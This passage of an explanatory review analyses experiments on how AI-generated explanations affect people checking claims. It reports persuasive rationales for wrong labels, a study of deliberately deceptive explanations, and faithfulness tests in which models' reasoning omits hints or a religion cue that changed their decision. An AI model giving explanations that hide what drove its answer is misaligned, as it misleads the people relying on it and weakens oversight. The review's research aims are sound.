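People accepted wrong answers more often than right ones when they saw only the answer. The researchers had chosen questions that most people got wrong in a pilot study, so the wrong answers sounded more likely. The important comparison is therefore between the rows.

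Explanations raised people's acceptance of right answers by 11 points and of wrong answers by nearly 5. Sources raised acceptance of right answers by 6 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10. The 6-point rise was not significant by itself, but the difference between the effects of sources on right and wrong answers was (p = 0.002). When people already had sources, adding an explanation raised acceptance of wrong answers by almost 9 points.

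People who saw only the answer accepted right answers 11 percentage points less often than wrong ones. Explanations still helped by narrowing that gap to about 5 points. With sources, people accepted right answers 5 points more often than wrong ones. The same break-even calculation, comparing explanations alone with sources alone, gives about 75 per cent. That is close to the 70 per cent from the ChatGPT experiment, even though the questions were different and people got links instead of passages.

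Most participants didn't open the sources, so they benefited little from the content. Of the 308, 189 never clicked a link and only 45 clicked at least one every time they had the chance. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked gave the correct answer only 37 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for those who didn't. The people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with, so reading the sources may not explain the difference.

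Some participants treated links as a sign that an answer was reliable. Kim and colleagues warn that fake or irrelevant links could therefore worsen over-reliance. The experiment can't show whether this happens, because its sources were good.

Contradictions seemed to help people reject wrong answers. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted the wrong answer 70 per cent of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83 per cent when it didn't. The researchers didn't assign contradictions at random, so something else about those three questions may have contributed to the difference, but the result fits what participants wrote in the ChatGPT experiment.

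Software could point out contradictions when they occur. *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), an experiment on choosing products, tested a related idea. When colours marked the parts of an AI answer that might be wrong, people spotted considerably more errors.

Before their larger experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud. Participants reached the right answer 11 times even though ChatGPT gave a wrong one, and in seven of those cases they had checked sources. Nine of the 16 thought ChatGPT's explanations were at least partly faithful to how it had reached its answers. Neither study tested whether they were.

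### When people do open the evidence

The experiment by Warren and colleagues found no effect of explanations on reliance. Participants could open the evidence with one click, without leaving the page, and about 64 per cent opened both documents for every claim. The explanations also quoted the documents, which may have made it easier to notice when a quotation didn't support the verdict. One participant wrote, "Sometimes by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic."

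The task probably helped too. Participants chose between using the system's verdict and doing more research, so anyone with doubts could choose more research without having to work out whether the claim was true. Journalists face a similar choice before publication, but for them, unlike the participants, more research takes time.

Explanations still made people read less. About 83 per cent of those without an explanation opened all the evidence, compared with 55 to 57 per cent of those with one. In this experiment people read enough to keep over-reliance from increasing, but the documents were short. Warren and colleagues warn that misleading quotations may be harder to catch in longer or more complex documents.

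### Experiments with newer models

The trade-off between speed and catching errors also appears with newer models. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 members of the public to check details that an AI system had supposedly extracted from science articles, such as where a study took place. About 30 per cent of the details were wrong. Everyone saw the AI's answers with either the full article, three passages from it, or an explanation from GPT-OSS-20B, an open model OpenAI released in 2025.

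| | Full article | Three passages | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per answer | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Accuracy (%) | 85.7 | 83.1 | 80.8 |
| Answers accepted (%) | 71.5 | 64.7 | 86.5 |

The differences in overall accuracy were not significant. But people given explanations accepted 86.5 per cent of the answers, although only about 70 per cent were right. We can estimate from these figures that they caught about 40 per cent of the wrong answers, compared with about 81 per cent for people given passages and about 74 per cent for people given the full article. People given explanations also accepted about 98 per cent of the right answers, compared with 84 per cent for people given passages.

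The break-even point between explanations and passages is then about 74 per cent, again close to the earlier figures. Between explanations and the full article, it is about 82 per cent. Every group saw the same kind of AI answer, so the extra over-reliance must have come from the explanations. However, the researchers had asked the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, although it sometimes argued against an answer instead. A tool that checked the answers before explaining them might do less harm.

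Passages can also leave out information that readers need. For answers that summarised several parts of an article, people with the full text were more accurate than those with explanations, and seemed somewhat more accurate than those with passages, whose three paragraphs may not have contained everything they needed. In the ChatGPT experiment, the ten passages contained all the necessary evidence for only 81.5 per cent of the claims. For the rest, ChatGPT's accuracy fell to 68 per cent, and people also did worse, whatever kind of help they had.

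*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger set of experiments at Google DeepMind, in which crowdworkers checked sentences written by Gemini, Google's language model. The AI checker was 87.7 per cent accurate overall, well above the break-even point, but only 60.5 per cent accurate on the 280 sentences where it was least confident. A person's help is most useful on these sentences, and unaided people were more accurate than the AI on them.

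The researchers tested nine ways of helping people judge these sentences. Only one, showing search results and quotations from web pages without a verdict or reasoning, significantly raised overall accuracy. People given this evidence were 79 per cent accurate when the AI's verdict, which they did not see, was right, compared with 71 per cent for people without help. When the verdict was wrong, the figures were 64 and 62 per cent.

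Adding the AI's verdicts and reasoning raised accuracy to 84–86 per cent when the AI was right, but made people significantly less accurate than without help when it was wrong. A verdict alone did not significantly reduce accuracy. This suggests that reasons can make a wrong verdict more persuasive, though Jain and colleagues don't report a direct test of the difference between the two.

The study also tested a contrastive display, which gave a full argument for each verdict. It caused no over-reliance but didn't help either, even when the AI was right. The display was very long, so people may have ignored it.

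A newsroom could use the model's confidence to choose which claims people check. Si and colleagues had suggested showing explanations when they are likely to be right and passages otherwise. Jain and colleagues went further and let the AI decide alone when it was confident. For the remaining sentences, they took the majority vote of several people who had seen the evidence. This combination was 91.3 per cent accurate, compared with 87.7 for the AI alone. Jain's team chose the confidence cut-off using the same sentences on which they measured accuracy, so the gain may be smaller on new ones.

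### What the saved time is worth to a journalist

The participants in all these experiments were members of the public, and the results could differ for journalists, who have more practice at checking claims. When Jain and colleagues repeated part of their work with crowdworkers who had become more experienced, accuracy without help was 83 per cent across the full set of sentences, up from 75. On the sentences where the AI was least confident, search results and quotations no longer helped, and showing everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, made people less accurate. Fact-checkers might also gain less from such help than the earlier averages suggest.

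How much speed matters also depends on the job. A fact-checker who spends a day on one claim gains little from saving a minute and a half, and needs the sources for the published article anyway. At the speeds in the ChatGPT experiment, an analyst sorting 1,000 claims would save about 25 hours by reading explanations instead of passages. It could make sense to sort claims with explanations first and then read the sources for anything that might be published. But if a wrong explanation leads the analyst to dismiss an important claim, nobody will look at its sources. The analyst would need to check a random sample of the dismissed claims against sources to estimate how often that happens.

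## Explanations written to support a wrong label

Language models can write arguments for a wrong label about as fluently as for a right one, and lay readers who see only the wrong argument tend to move towards the wrong label. In the ChatGPT experiment, the wrong explanations came from the model's own mistakes. Other researchers have chosen the label themselves and prompted a model to justify it, so that they could compare rationales for the right and wrong labels on the same post or headline. These rationales can't be faithful, because the model didn't choose the label. The same is true in working systems where a second model justifies the classifier's label.

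### Two rationales for one tweet

Wang, Hee and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation*, used GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, to generate two explanations for each of 100 tweets, one for why it was hateful and one for why it was not. One tweet began "maybe ban the nazis before u wanna worry about me tweeting". According to the "hateful" explanation, the tweet played down Nazi ideology and treated people who worry about it as overreacting. According to the "not hateful" explanation, the writer made no derogatory statements about Nazis and only suggested that the government ban them first.

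Neither rationale is a good interpretation of the tweet. The writer wants Nazis banned, so the tweet doesn't play them down. The survey defined hateful speech as an attack on people for characteristics such as race or religion, so "not hateful" seems to be the right label. But the rationale for that label is odd, because it implies that insulting Nazis would have made the tweet more hateful.

Three people rated the tweet without an explanation, on a scale from 1 (not hateful) to 5 (hateful), and gave it 2, 2 and 4. Three others read the rationale for "hateful" and gave it 4, 1 and 4, which would turn the majority label from not hateful to hateful. Yet these readers rated the rationale's persuasiveness at an average of 2 out of 5. It may have influenced them even though they found it unpersuasive, or they may have been people who would have found the tweet hateful anyway.

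The tweets came from HateXplain, a collection in which three people labelled each post. Wang and colleagues took 25 tweets that all three had labelled hateful, 25 that all three had labelled normal, and 50 on which they had split two to one. They recruited 2,400 Americans through two websites for paid online tasks, and each person judged one tweet. For each label, GPT-3 wrote a short rationale and a longer, step-by-step one.

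For hateful tweets, participants gave the short rationales an average persuasiveness rating of 3.60 out of 5 when the label was right and 2.33 when it was wrong. For non-hateful tweets, they found rationales for the wrong label more persuasive than those for the right one (3.37 against 3.03), and also rated them higher for fluency, informativeness and soundness. Wang and colleagues point out that many of the non-hateful tweets contained slurs or other offensive language, which makes "hateful" the easier label to defend. A moderator who always sided with the more persuasive rationale would therefore tend to remove harmless posts.

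### How the rationales changed people's ratings

The table shows people's ratings of how hateful the tweets were after reading each kind of explanation. "Right" and "wrong" are relative to the majority label in HateXplain. The last column shows how much higher people rated the hateful tweets than the others, so a larger number means they told the two apart better.

| Average hatefulness (1–5) | Non-hateful tweets | Hateful tweets | Difference |
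|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 3.16 | 3.96 | 0.80 |
| Short rationale, right label | 2.73 | 3.94 | 1.21 |
| Short rationale, wrong label | 3.64 | 3.57 | −0.07 |
| Step-by-step rationale, right label | 2.69 | 4.39 | 1.70 |
| Step-by-step rationale, wrong label | 3.25 | 3.81 | 0.56 |
| Both short rationales | 3.14 | 3.97 | 0.83 |
| Both step-by-step rationales | 3.13 | 4.11 | 0.98 |

After reading short rationales for the wrong label, people rated hateful tweets as no more hateful than non-hateful ones. Step-by-step rationales did less harm than short ones when they were wrong and helped more when they were right. Wang and colleagues suggest that arguing at length for a wrong label required GPT-3 to make up a convoluted case, which readers found unsound. Such flaws may become rarer as models improve, as may the contradictions that revealed some of ChatGPT's mistakes.

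No group saw a label without a rationale, so the label alone may have caused some of these changes. A person who reads "This tweet is hateful because" learns the system's answer before reaching the reason.

Wang and colleagues also report that the explanations led people to misclassify roughly 20 per cent of tweets. They counted a tweet as misclassified if the majority label from three people who had read an explanation differed from the majority label from three others who hadn't. This comparison doesn't use HateXplain's labels, so the figure would include tweets that people labelled correctly because of an explanation.

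Two panels of three people can also disagree by chance. Suppose each person has an 80 per cent chance of calling a tweet hateful. At least two of the three will then do so about 90 per cent of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2), and two such panels will reach different majorities about 19 per cent of the time, even if nobody has read an explanation. Chance disagreement was likely in this experiment because HateXplain's annotators had disagreed on half of the tweets. A second panel without explanations would have shown how much of the 20 per cent would occur without them. The changes in average ratings are better evidence that the rationales influenced people, since Wang and colleagues tested those changes for statistical significance.

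### Showing both sides of a hate-speech decision

When people saw both rationales, their average ratings were close to those of people who saw none. Wang and colleagues recommend showing both because it reduces the risk of misleading moderators. But it also removed most of the benefit of a rationale for the right label. With both short rationales, people told hateful tweets from non-hateful ones about as well as they did without help.

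An average can also stay the same because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Many tweets still got a different majority label when people read both short rationales, though fewer did when people read the step-by-step pairs. The step-by-step pairs averaged 173 words, which take about 45 seconds to read, more than twice as long as the Snapchat moderators spent on a whole post. Of the 300 people who received these pairs, 69 rated the tweet without scrolling down to read everything. Fewer labels changed when Wang and colleagues excluded these people, but people who scroll to the end may be more careful in general.

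The researchers also had GPT-3 describe the context of each tweet without arguing for a label. Readers rated these descriptions lowest for quality, yet told hateful and non-hateful tweets apart about as well as people who had read a short rationale for the right label. Hateful tweets averaged 4.05 and non-hateful ones 2.82, although the paper's figures for the change in each don't quite match these averages. Such descriptions could be useful because nobody has to know the right label to ask for them.

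However, the model can get the context wrong. GPT-3 connected the Nazi tweet to a recent controversy over Twitter's bans, which the tweet didn't mention, and the three people who read its explanation rated the tweet 3, 4 and 3. Wang and colleagues found that for many hateful tweets, most people who read the context judged the tweet non-hateful. A reporter would do better to open the thread and see what the writer was replying to.

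### False labels on headlines, with and without a reason

In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) included a label-only group to test whether the wrong rationales misled people or the wrong labels would have done so by themselves. They asked 589 Americans to rate 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, people saw feedback from an AI system, which was wrong about half the time, and could change their answer.

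*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, reports that 289 people saw only "This is true" or "This is false", and 300 also saw a reason written by GPT-3. One false headline said that Planned Parenthood, an American organisation that provides abortions and other health care, had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza". The honest explanation was that the organisation had said nothing about such an event. The deceptive explanation was that the headline was true because Planned Parenthood was about to launch a national bus tour for a campaign named "Abortion Without Apology".

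The averages below come from adding up the terms of the statistical model in the 2025 paper's appendix.

| Average belief after feedback (1–5) | Label only | Label and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| True headline, right label | 3.62 | 3.77 |
| True headline, wrong label | 2.61 | 2.36 |
| False headline, right label | 1.68 | 1.61 |
| False headline, wrong label | 2.39 | 2.64 |

The difference in belief between wrongly and rightly labeled headlines was larger when the labels came with explanations. For false headlines, belief was 0.71 points higher after a wrong label than after a right one without explanations, and 1.03 points higher with them. For true headlines, belief was 1.01 points lower after a wrong label than after a right one without explanations, and 1.41 points lower with them.

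The paper's main text gives larger figures for true headlines, a fall of 1.72 points and a further 0.72 with explanations. These are interaction terms, which measure how much the effect on true headlines differs from the effect on false ones. The 1.72, for example, is the 1.01-point fall for true headlines plus the 0.71-point rise for false ones.

Comparing the two columns shows that when the label was wrong, adding an explanation moved belief another quarter of a point in the wrong direction, for both true and false headlines. The label had a much larger effect, but the explanation was enough to change which headlines people believed more. With wrong labels alone, people still found true headlines slightly more believable than false ones, but with wrong explanations added, they found the true headlines less believable.

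Explanations widened the difference between true and false headlines by 0.22 points when the label was right, but reduced it by 0.50 when the label was wrong. They therefore do better than bare labels only if more than about 69 per cent of labels are right, which is close to the break-even point between explanations and source passages in the ChatGPT experiment. This figure is rough, and people may rely more on a system that isn't wrong half the time.

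In the second half of the experiment, 610 other people rated trivia statements. Wrong labels had a larger effect than in the first half, but adding explanations made no significant difference. People who saw a false statement labelled true rated it 3.48 with the label alone and 3.47 with an explanation. They may have followed the label because they knew so little about the topics.

At least one trivia item was mislabelled. In the earlier version of the paper, Danry and colleagues list "The black box in a plane is black" as true, so the correct explanation that it is bright orange counted as deceptive. This doesn't affect the results for headlines, but it makes the trivia results a little less reliable.

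### Whether deceptive explanations persuade more than honest ones

Danry and colleagues conclude that deceptive explanations are more persuasive than honest ones. They measured persuasion by how far people's ratings moved, in either direction, after the feedback. On true headlines, ratings moved by 0.94 points after a deceptive explanation and 0.54 after an honest one. On false headlines, they moved by 0.68 and 0.39. This comparison wasn't in the analysis plan the researchers registered before the experiment. The paper's title says that people changed their beliefs "more often", but these figures show how far ratings moved.

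(The appendix table labels these results as headlines and trivia, not as true and false headlines. But its two columns add up to exactly 6,000 ratings, the number of headline ratings from people who saw explanations, so the column labels are probably wrong.)

People who already lean toward the correct answer have less room to move further toward it. On a scale of 1 to 5, someone who rates a true headline at 4 can rise by only one point after an honest explanation but can fall by three after a deceptive one. If each explanation moved this person a quarter of the possible distance, the honest one would add 0.25 points and the deceptive one would subtract 0.75. The deceptive explanation would look three times as persuasive, although both had the same relative effect.

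The paper doesn't report average ratings before the feedback, but we can estimate them by assuming that nearly all movement was towards the system's answer. Ratings of true headlines averaged 3.77 after honest explanations, having moved by 0.54, so they started at about 3.2. The same calculation for deceptive explanations gives 3.3. For false headlines, the estimate is about 2.0 with either kind of explanation. People judged the same headlines in both cases, so the close match suggests the estimates are roughly right.

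| | Room to move | Movement | Share of room used |
|---|---|---|---|
| True headline, honest explanation | 1.7 | 0.54 | 31% |
| True headline, deceptive explanation | 2.3 | 0.94 | 42% |
| False headline, honest explanation | 1.0 | 0.39 | 40% |
| False headline, deceptive explanation | 3.0 | 0.68 | 23% |

By this measure, deceptive explanations were more persuasive than honest ones for true headlines and less persuasive for false ones. So it may have been easier to make people doubt a true headline than to reassure them about it. That could matter to an editor deciding whether to drop a story, but it is a narrower finding than the paper claims, and it doesn't show that deception is generally more persuasive than honesty.

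### Logic, reflection and self-rated knowledge

Danry and colleagues also looked for things that might protect people from deceptive explanations, including the explanation's logic. An explanation is logically valid if the label must be true whenever the explanation is true. The explanation about the bus tour is invalid because the tour could go ahead without anyone announcing an "Abort-a-Palooza".

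For false headlines, invalid deceptive explanations did 0.35 points less harm than valid ones (p = 0.02). For true headlines, validity made no significant difference. The researchers suggest teaching people to spot invalid arguments, but the evidence for this is thin. There were only 28 headlines, each with one deceptive explanation, so valid and invalid explanations were never compared on the same headline. The researchers also say that this analysis covered only people who saw explanations, but the table lists 11,780 ratings, the total for everyone. Even a valid explanation can rest on an invented fact, so fact-checkers would still have to check the facts.

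Cognitive reflection is the ability to resist an answer that comes quickly to mind but is wrong. People who scored higher on a three-question test of it were not significantly better protected, though a test that short could have missed a modest benefit.

Danry and colleagues report that people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were more likely to believe false headlines after a deceptive explanation. This seems to be another misreading of an interaction term. In the other three conditions, people whose self-rated knowledge was one standard deviation higher rated false headlines 0.11 to 0.18 points lower. With a deceptive explanation, the difference was only 0.05 points. People who considered themselves knowledgeable lost most of a small advantage, but they did not become more likely than others to believe false headlines. Participants also rated their knowledge after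 seeing the explanation, which may have made them feel better informed.

GPT-3 is now very old, but the researchers selected some of its better explanations. They generated five honest and five deceptive explanations for each of 40 headlines, ranked them by how closely they matched the headline and how little they repeated themselves, and checked the best ones by hand. Current models could probably produce explanations of this quality without this selection.

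However, the participants were members of the public, and the task gave them no sources to consult. A fact-checker would look for the bus tour and then for the announcement. Professionals who know their field may also be harder to mislead, as the Snapchat moderators seem to have been.

### Wrong answers that sound right in other subjects

Explanations from newer models can also make wrong answers seem more convincing, though the size of the effect is less certain than some papers suggest. Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024) call this "adversarial helpfulness" in *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*. They took 500 common-sense questions, picked the second-best answer to each and told a model to convince people that this answer was correct. Paid online workers rated how convincing the answer was, from 1 to 5, before and after reading the explanation.

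GPT-4's explanations raised the average rating from 2.96 to 3.53, while Claude's raised it from 3.66 to 3.72 and GPT-3.5's from 3.74 to 3.84. People gave the first rating before they saw any explanation, so the starting averages should have been similar for all three models. The large differences between them suggest that the groups of raters differed, and the researchers report poor agreement between raters. GPT-4's larger increase therefore may not mean that it was the most persuasive model.

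Some of the wrong answers were also quite reasonable. One question asked what the government sometimes has too much of, and GPT-3.5 had to write an explanation supporting the answer "trouble". A reader convinced by that explanation had made at most a small mistake.

The raters gave GPT-4's explanations 4.68 out of 5 for factual correctness. Ajwani and colleagues also used a later version of GPT-4 to look for persuasion techniques, and it found selective evidence in 79 per cent of these explanations. A fact-checker could therefore confirm every statement in such an explanation and still reach the wrong answer, so they would also need to ask what it leaves out.

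Fan, Zhang and Yuan (*When AI Persuades*, 2026) asked 205 lay participants to rate their trust in answers to exam-style questions on a scale from 1 to 7. Each person saw 40 answers, 30 of them wrong, all with explanations from Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta. In about 65 per cent of cases, people named the explanation as the main reason for their rating. Average trust in those cases was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones. The abstract describes trust in explanations for wrong and right answers as nearly identical, but this is true only of those cases.

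Choosing these cases brings the two averages closer together. People who recognise a mistake from their own knowledge will probably name that knowledge as their reason, so the comparison leaves out their ratings. When people did rely on their own knowledge, they rated wrong answers 4.47 and right answers 5.76 on average. Across all cases, right answers scored 0.37 points higher.

The results also varied by subject:

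| Average trust (1–7) | Wrong answers | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Politics and history | 3.71 | 5.00 |
| Social sciences and law | 3.92 | 5.04 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 |
| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 |

This might give a reporter some comfort when checking political claims, but not medical ones. However, the experiment used exam questions and measured participants' trust without asking them to choose an answer. It also had no label-only group, so some wrong answers may have seemed trustworthy even without an explanation.

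In nearly every subject, people put more trust in explanations that cited studies or statistics. Fan and colleagues suggest that software should check each citation and figure against a source and mark the ones it can't confirm. They haven't tested this, but it would show fact-checkers which citations and figures to look up.

In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to write arguments for and against answers to 100 common-sense questions. One question asked where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the expected answer was the bedroom. The argument for the bedroom was that it is private and quiet, and the argument against it was that many people share one. The researchers collected 3,000 ratings, from 1 to 5, of how plausible the answers were and compared them with ratings from an earlier study in which people saw no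 arguments.

Arguments for wrong answers raised those answers' ratings by almost half a point, while arguments for right answers lowered their ratings by 0.26 points on one set of questions and 0.44 on the other. Limited room for ratings to rise can't explain a fall. Palta and colleagues think that when a model argues for something obvious, people start to doubt that it is obvious. However, the ratings without arguments came from different people in an earlier study, so a difference between the groups could account for some of the fall.

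How far a score can fall does matter for the arguments against an answer. These arguments lowered the scores of right answers by more than a point and those of wrong answers by only about half a point, but right answers started much higher. As a share of the maximum possible fall, scores dropped 45 per cent for right answers and 37 per cent for wrong ones on one set of questions, and 32 per cent for both on the other.

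Seeing both arguments made people less able to tell right answers from wrong ones. The difference between their average ratings of right and wrong answers shrank from about 1.8 to 1.0 points on the first set of questions and from 1.9 to 1.5 on the second. Showing both sides did not have this effect in the hate-speech experiment, probably because many of the tweets were already disputed, whereas most of the common-sense questions had a clear answer that a counterargument could cast doubt on.

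In their opinion paper *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) cite all three of these papers in warning that convincing explanations can hide wrong outputs. They propose, but don't test, using language models as advocates that present arguments for several answers and leave the decision to a person. The results so far suggest that this would suit a disputed post better than a settled fact. A tool that always writes one paragraph for each side would automatically produce what journalists know as false balance, in which a weak case gets the same space as a strong one.

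## Experiments with planted cues that rationales leave out

When a model picks its own label, instead of defending one that experimenters chose, a reader usually can't tell whether the rationale is faithful. Researchers test this by planting a cue, such as a hint at the answer, and checking whether the rationale mentions the cue when it changes the model's answer. Models often leave the cue out, but how often depends heavily on the cue, the model and how omissions are counted.

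### How the method works

Suppose a classifier writes a rationale and then a label for each of 200 posts. One of them is "Pensioners are snails behind the wheel and cause half the crashes in this town". The policy protects age and applies to the words of a post wherever they appear, so the name of a newspaper should make no difference. A tester could check this as follows:

1. Run the classifier on each post alone. It labels the pensioner post hateful because it "compares older people to a slow animal".
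2. Run it again with the line "Published in the Evening Courier", an invented newspaper with a good reputation. The label is now "not hateful" because the post is "a light-hearted complaint about driving".
3. Keep only the posts whose label changed from hateful to not hateful. Say there are 40.
4. Count how many of those 40 new rationales mention the newspaper. Say there are 10.

The mention rate is 10 / 40, or 25 per cent. This excludes the other 160 posts because the cue made no difference there, so their rationales didn't need to mention it.

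Some of the 40 labels might have changed anyway. A language model can answer the same question differently on different runs, and Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that even removing a comma can change its output. The tester could estimate how often this happens by adding an irrelevant line, such as "Published on a Tuesday". If 8 posts then change from hateful to not hateful, about 8 of the 40 changes probably had nothing to do with the newspaper, and their rationales were accurate in not mentioning it. The mention rate for the rest would be 10 / 32, or 31 per cent.

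The cue here sits beside the post. Other tests edit the content itself, for instance by adding a word to it.

### Hints in multiple-choice questions

Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They gave models reasoning tasks with a cue in the prompt, such as a pattern in the position of the right answers or a suggestion from a supposed expert. Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me* that the models' answers followed the cues, but their step-by-step explanations didn't mention them.

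Reasoning models generate a long stretch of working before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested two of them with six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. The reasoning that left out the hint was longer than the reasoning that mentioned it, so a detailed explanation can still leave out what changed the answer. When the researchers rewarded models during training for using the hints, the models used them more but mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

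Young ran a similar test on 12 openly available reasoning models, the newest from early 2026. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six hints pointing to a wrong answer. One hint said that a Stanford professor believed that answer was correct, and another that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation. The five hints that added text changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 70 per cent of them. This rate ranged from 40 to 90 per cent across models and was not clearly higher for larger ones.

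DeepSeek-R1's mention rate was 75 per cent in this test, against 39 per cent in Anthropic's. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, the model may have changed, and the new test defined acknowledging a hint more broadly. So a mention rate from one test can't be treated as a fixed property of a model.

The measured rate of acknowledgement depends heavily on how acknowledgement is defined. Young's main figures come from an AI judge, which decided whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second method first searched for phrases such as "the professor believes" and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of AI judges. For the professor hint, the main judge found an acknowledgement in 54 per cent of cases and the second method in 97 per cent. Presumably the reasoning often mentioned the professor and then gave other grounds for the same answer. A fact-checker reading it would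 at least see the mention and could wonder how much it had affected the answer.

Chance may also partly explain why the mention rate was lowest, at 36 per cent, for the hint about an earlier conversation. That hint changed only 650 answers. When Young added no text and only moved the wrong answer to the top of the list, 186 answers changed to it. If about as many of the 650 would have changed without the hint, the mention rate for the rest could be as high as 50 per cent.

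Journalists usually read the final answer and not the model's reasoning, so Young searched both for words related to the hint. The table shows the results for eight of the models, with the judge's figures for comparison.

| Cases that mention the hint (%) | Reasoning, AI judge | Reasoning, word search | Final answer, word search |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 90 | 98 | 5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85 | 93 | 0 |
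| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81 | 90 | 1 |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 75 | 98 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75 | 96 | 73 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 73 | 94 | 9 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68 | 99 | 80 |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 40 | 60 | 30 |
| All 12 models | 70 | 88 | 29 |

Young concludes that the models recognise the hint but suppress it in their answers. That may be too strong, because the prompt told the models to select one answer and didn't ask for an explanation, so some final answers may have contained little more than a letter. The table still shows that the two texts can differ greatly, and a newsroom choosing a tool should ask which one its staff will see.

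### Decisions that change with a name or a religion

A person's name or religion is a more worrying cue than a hint about the right answer, which is easy to recognise as cheating. Names and religions appear in ordinary material, and a model can always find some other reason for its decision. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for such cues in decisions about job interviews, loan approvals and university admissions.

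The researchers had a language model read a small sample of applications and propose features that might sway a decision, such as gender or a formal writing style, rather than choosing the cues in advance. For each feature, a model wrote two versions of every application, one with the feature and one without it. The researchers then ran seven models on both versions and looked for decisions that differed. An AI judge checked whether the models' stated reasons cited the feature, and counted it as cited even if the model dismissed it as "not a factor".

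The two versions of one loan application differed by a single sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one and approved the other, citing the same debt-to-income ratio both times. The ratio was described as an insurmountable concern in the rejection but as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the approval. Neither explanation mentioned religion. A loan officer who read either one alone would have found a normal financial argument, and only comparing the two shows that the ratio can't have decided the outcome.

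Across 2,500 applications, Claude approved those from members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. Claude cited religion in its reasons in 12.4 per cent of the cases where the decision changed.

This low rate needs the same correction for chance as the newspaper example, because it includes decisions that changed at random. The researchers' statistical test allows for random changes, which should go in both directions about equally often. We estimate from the reported p-value that roughly 350 decisions changed, about 220 in favour of the minority religion and 130 against it. If chance explains the 130 and as many of the 220, religion accounts for only about 90. The explanations cited religion in about 43 of the 350 cases. Even if all 43 were among the 90, more than half of the explanations for decisions that depended on religion left it out.

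Most of the other effects were also small, between about 2 and 6 percentage points. Every unmentioned effect of gender favoured women, and every unmentioned effect of race or ethnicity favoured the minority group. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic shift, fair or not, and some of the features could be legitimate grounds for a decision. They discarded 42 per cent of the proposed features because the rewritten applications differed in unintended ways, but some of these differences may remain in the applications they kept.

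A rationale can mention a feature and still misrepresent its influence on the decision. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned race and gender far more often than the other models. In loan decisions, it described such details as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". The test counts this as a mention, so it would not have flagged race or gender even if they had affected the decision. For an editor, a statement that someone's ethnicity played no part in a decision is therefore weak evidence that the model ignored it.

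This study shows how a model could treat two authors differently while giving a plausible reason each time. It didn't involve classifying posts, so it doesn't measure how often an author's name changes a hate-speech label.

### Cues that occur in real news

Planted cues are artificial, since fact-checkers don't add a professor's opinion to a claim before checking it. But posts and articles do come with the names of outlets and authors, which can affect a model.

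Liao and Cao (2026), in *Brand-as-Memory*, made images of neutral news articles and changed only the newspaper's name at the top. They asked models that can read images whether this was "a credible, trustworthy news source". One model's scores, those of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, correspond to a 99.8 per cent chance of "yes" for the *New York Times* and a 1 per cent chance for the *National Enquirer*. The model ranked eight outlets much as a professional ratings site does, though it overrated the *Daily Mail*. The outlet had about 1.8 times as much effect as the quality of the evidence in the article, so a trusted name could outweigh warning signs in the text.

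But the question was about the source, so the model was right to use the outlet's name. Asking whether the article was true would have been a better test of a fact-checking tool. The model also answered in one word, so the experiment can't show whether a rationale would have mentioned the outlet.

Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, asked four models to rate how far they agreed with 4,800 statements on social and political topics and to explain their ratings. Each statement was presented under ten descriptions of its source. All four models agreed less when the statement was attributed to "a person from China". In one example, DeepSeek's reasoning model gave a statement supporting Taiwan's independence a score of 85 per cent when it came from "a person" and 0 when it came from "a person from China". The model's reasoning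 included the expectation that a Chinese person would support the One-China principle. That is a bad reason to reject an argument, but an editor who read it could overrule the score. The bias would have been much harder to catch if the rationale had only called the argument weak.

Not every label has such an effect. In *Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026), 505 people and three models rated the logic of news comments on a scale from 1 to 5. People who thought a human had written the comments gave the illogical ones an average of 3.35, while people who were told nothing about the author gave them 2.40. GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave much the same ratings whatever the label, so explanations that left it out would not have hidden a bias. A person reviewing the models' ratings might have been more biased than the models were.

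### Penalising a model for what it writes

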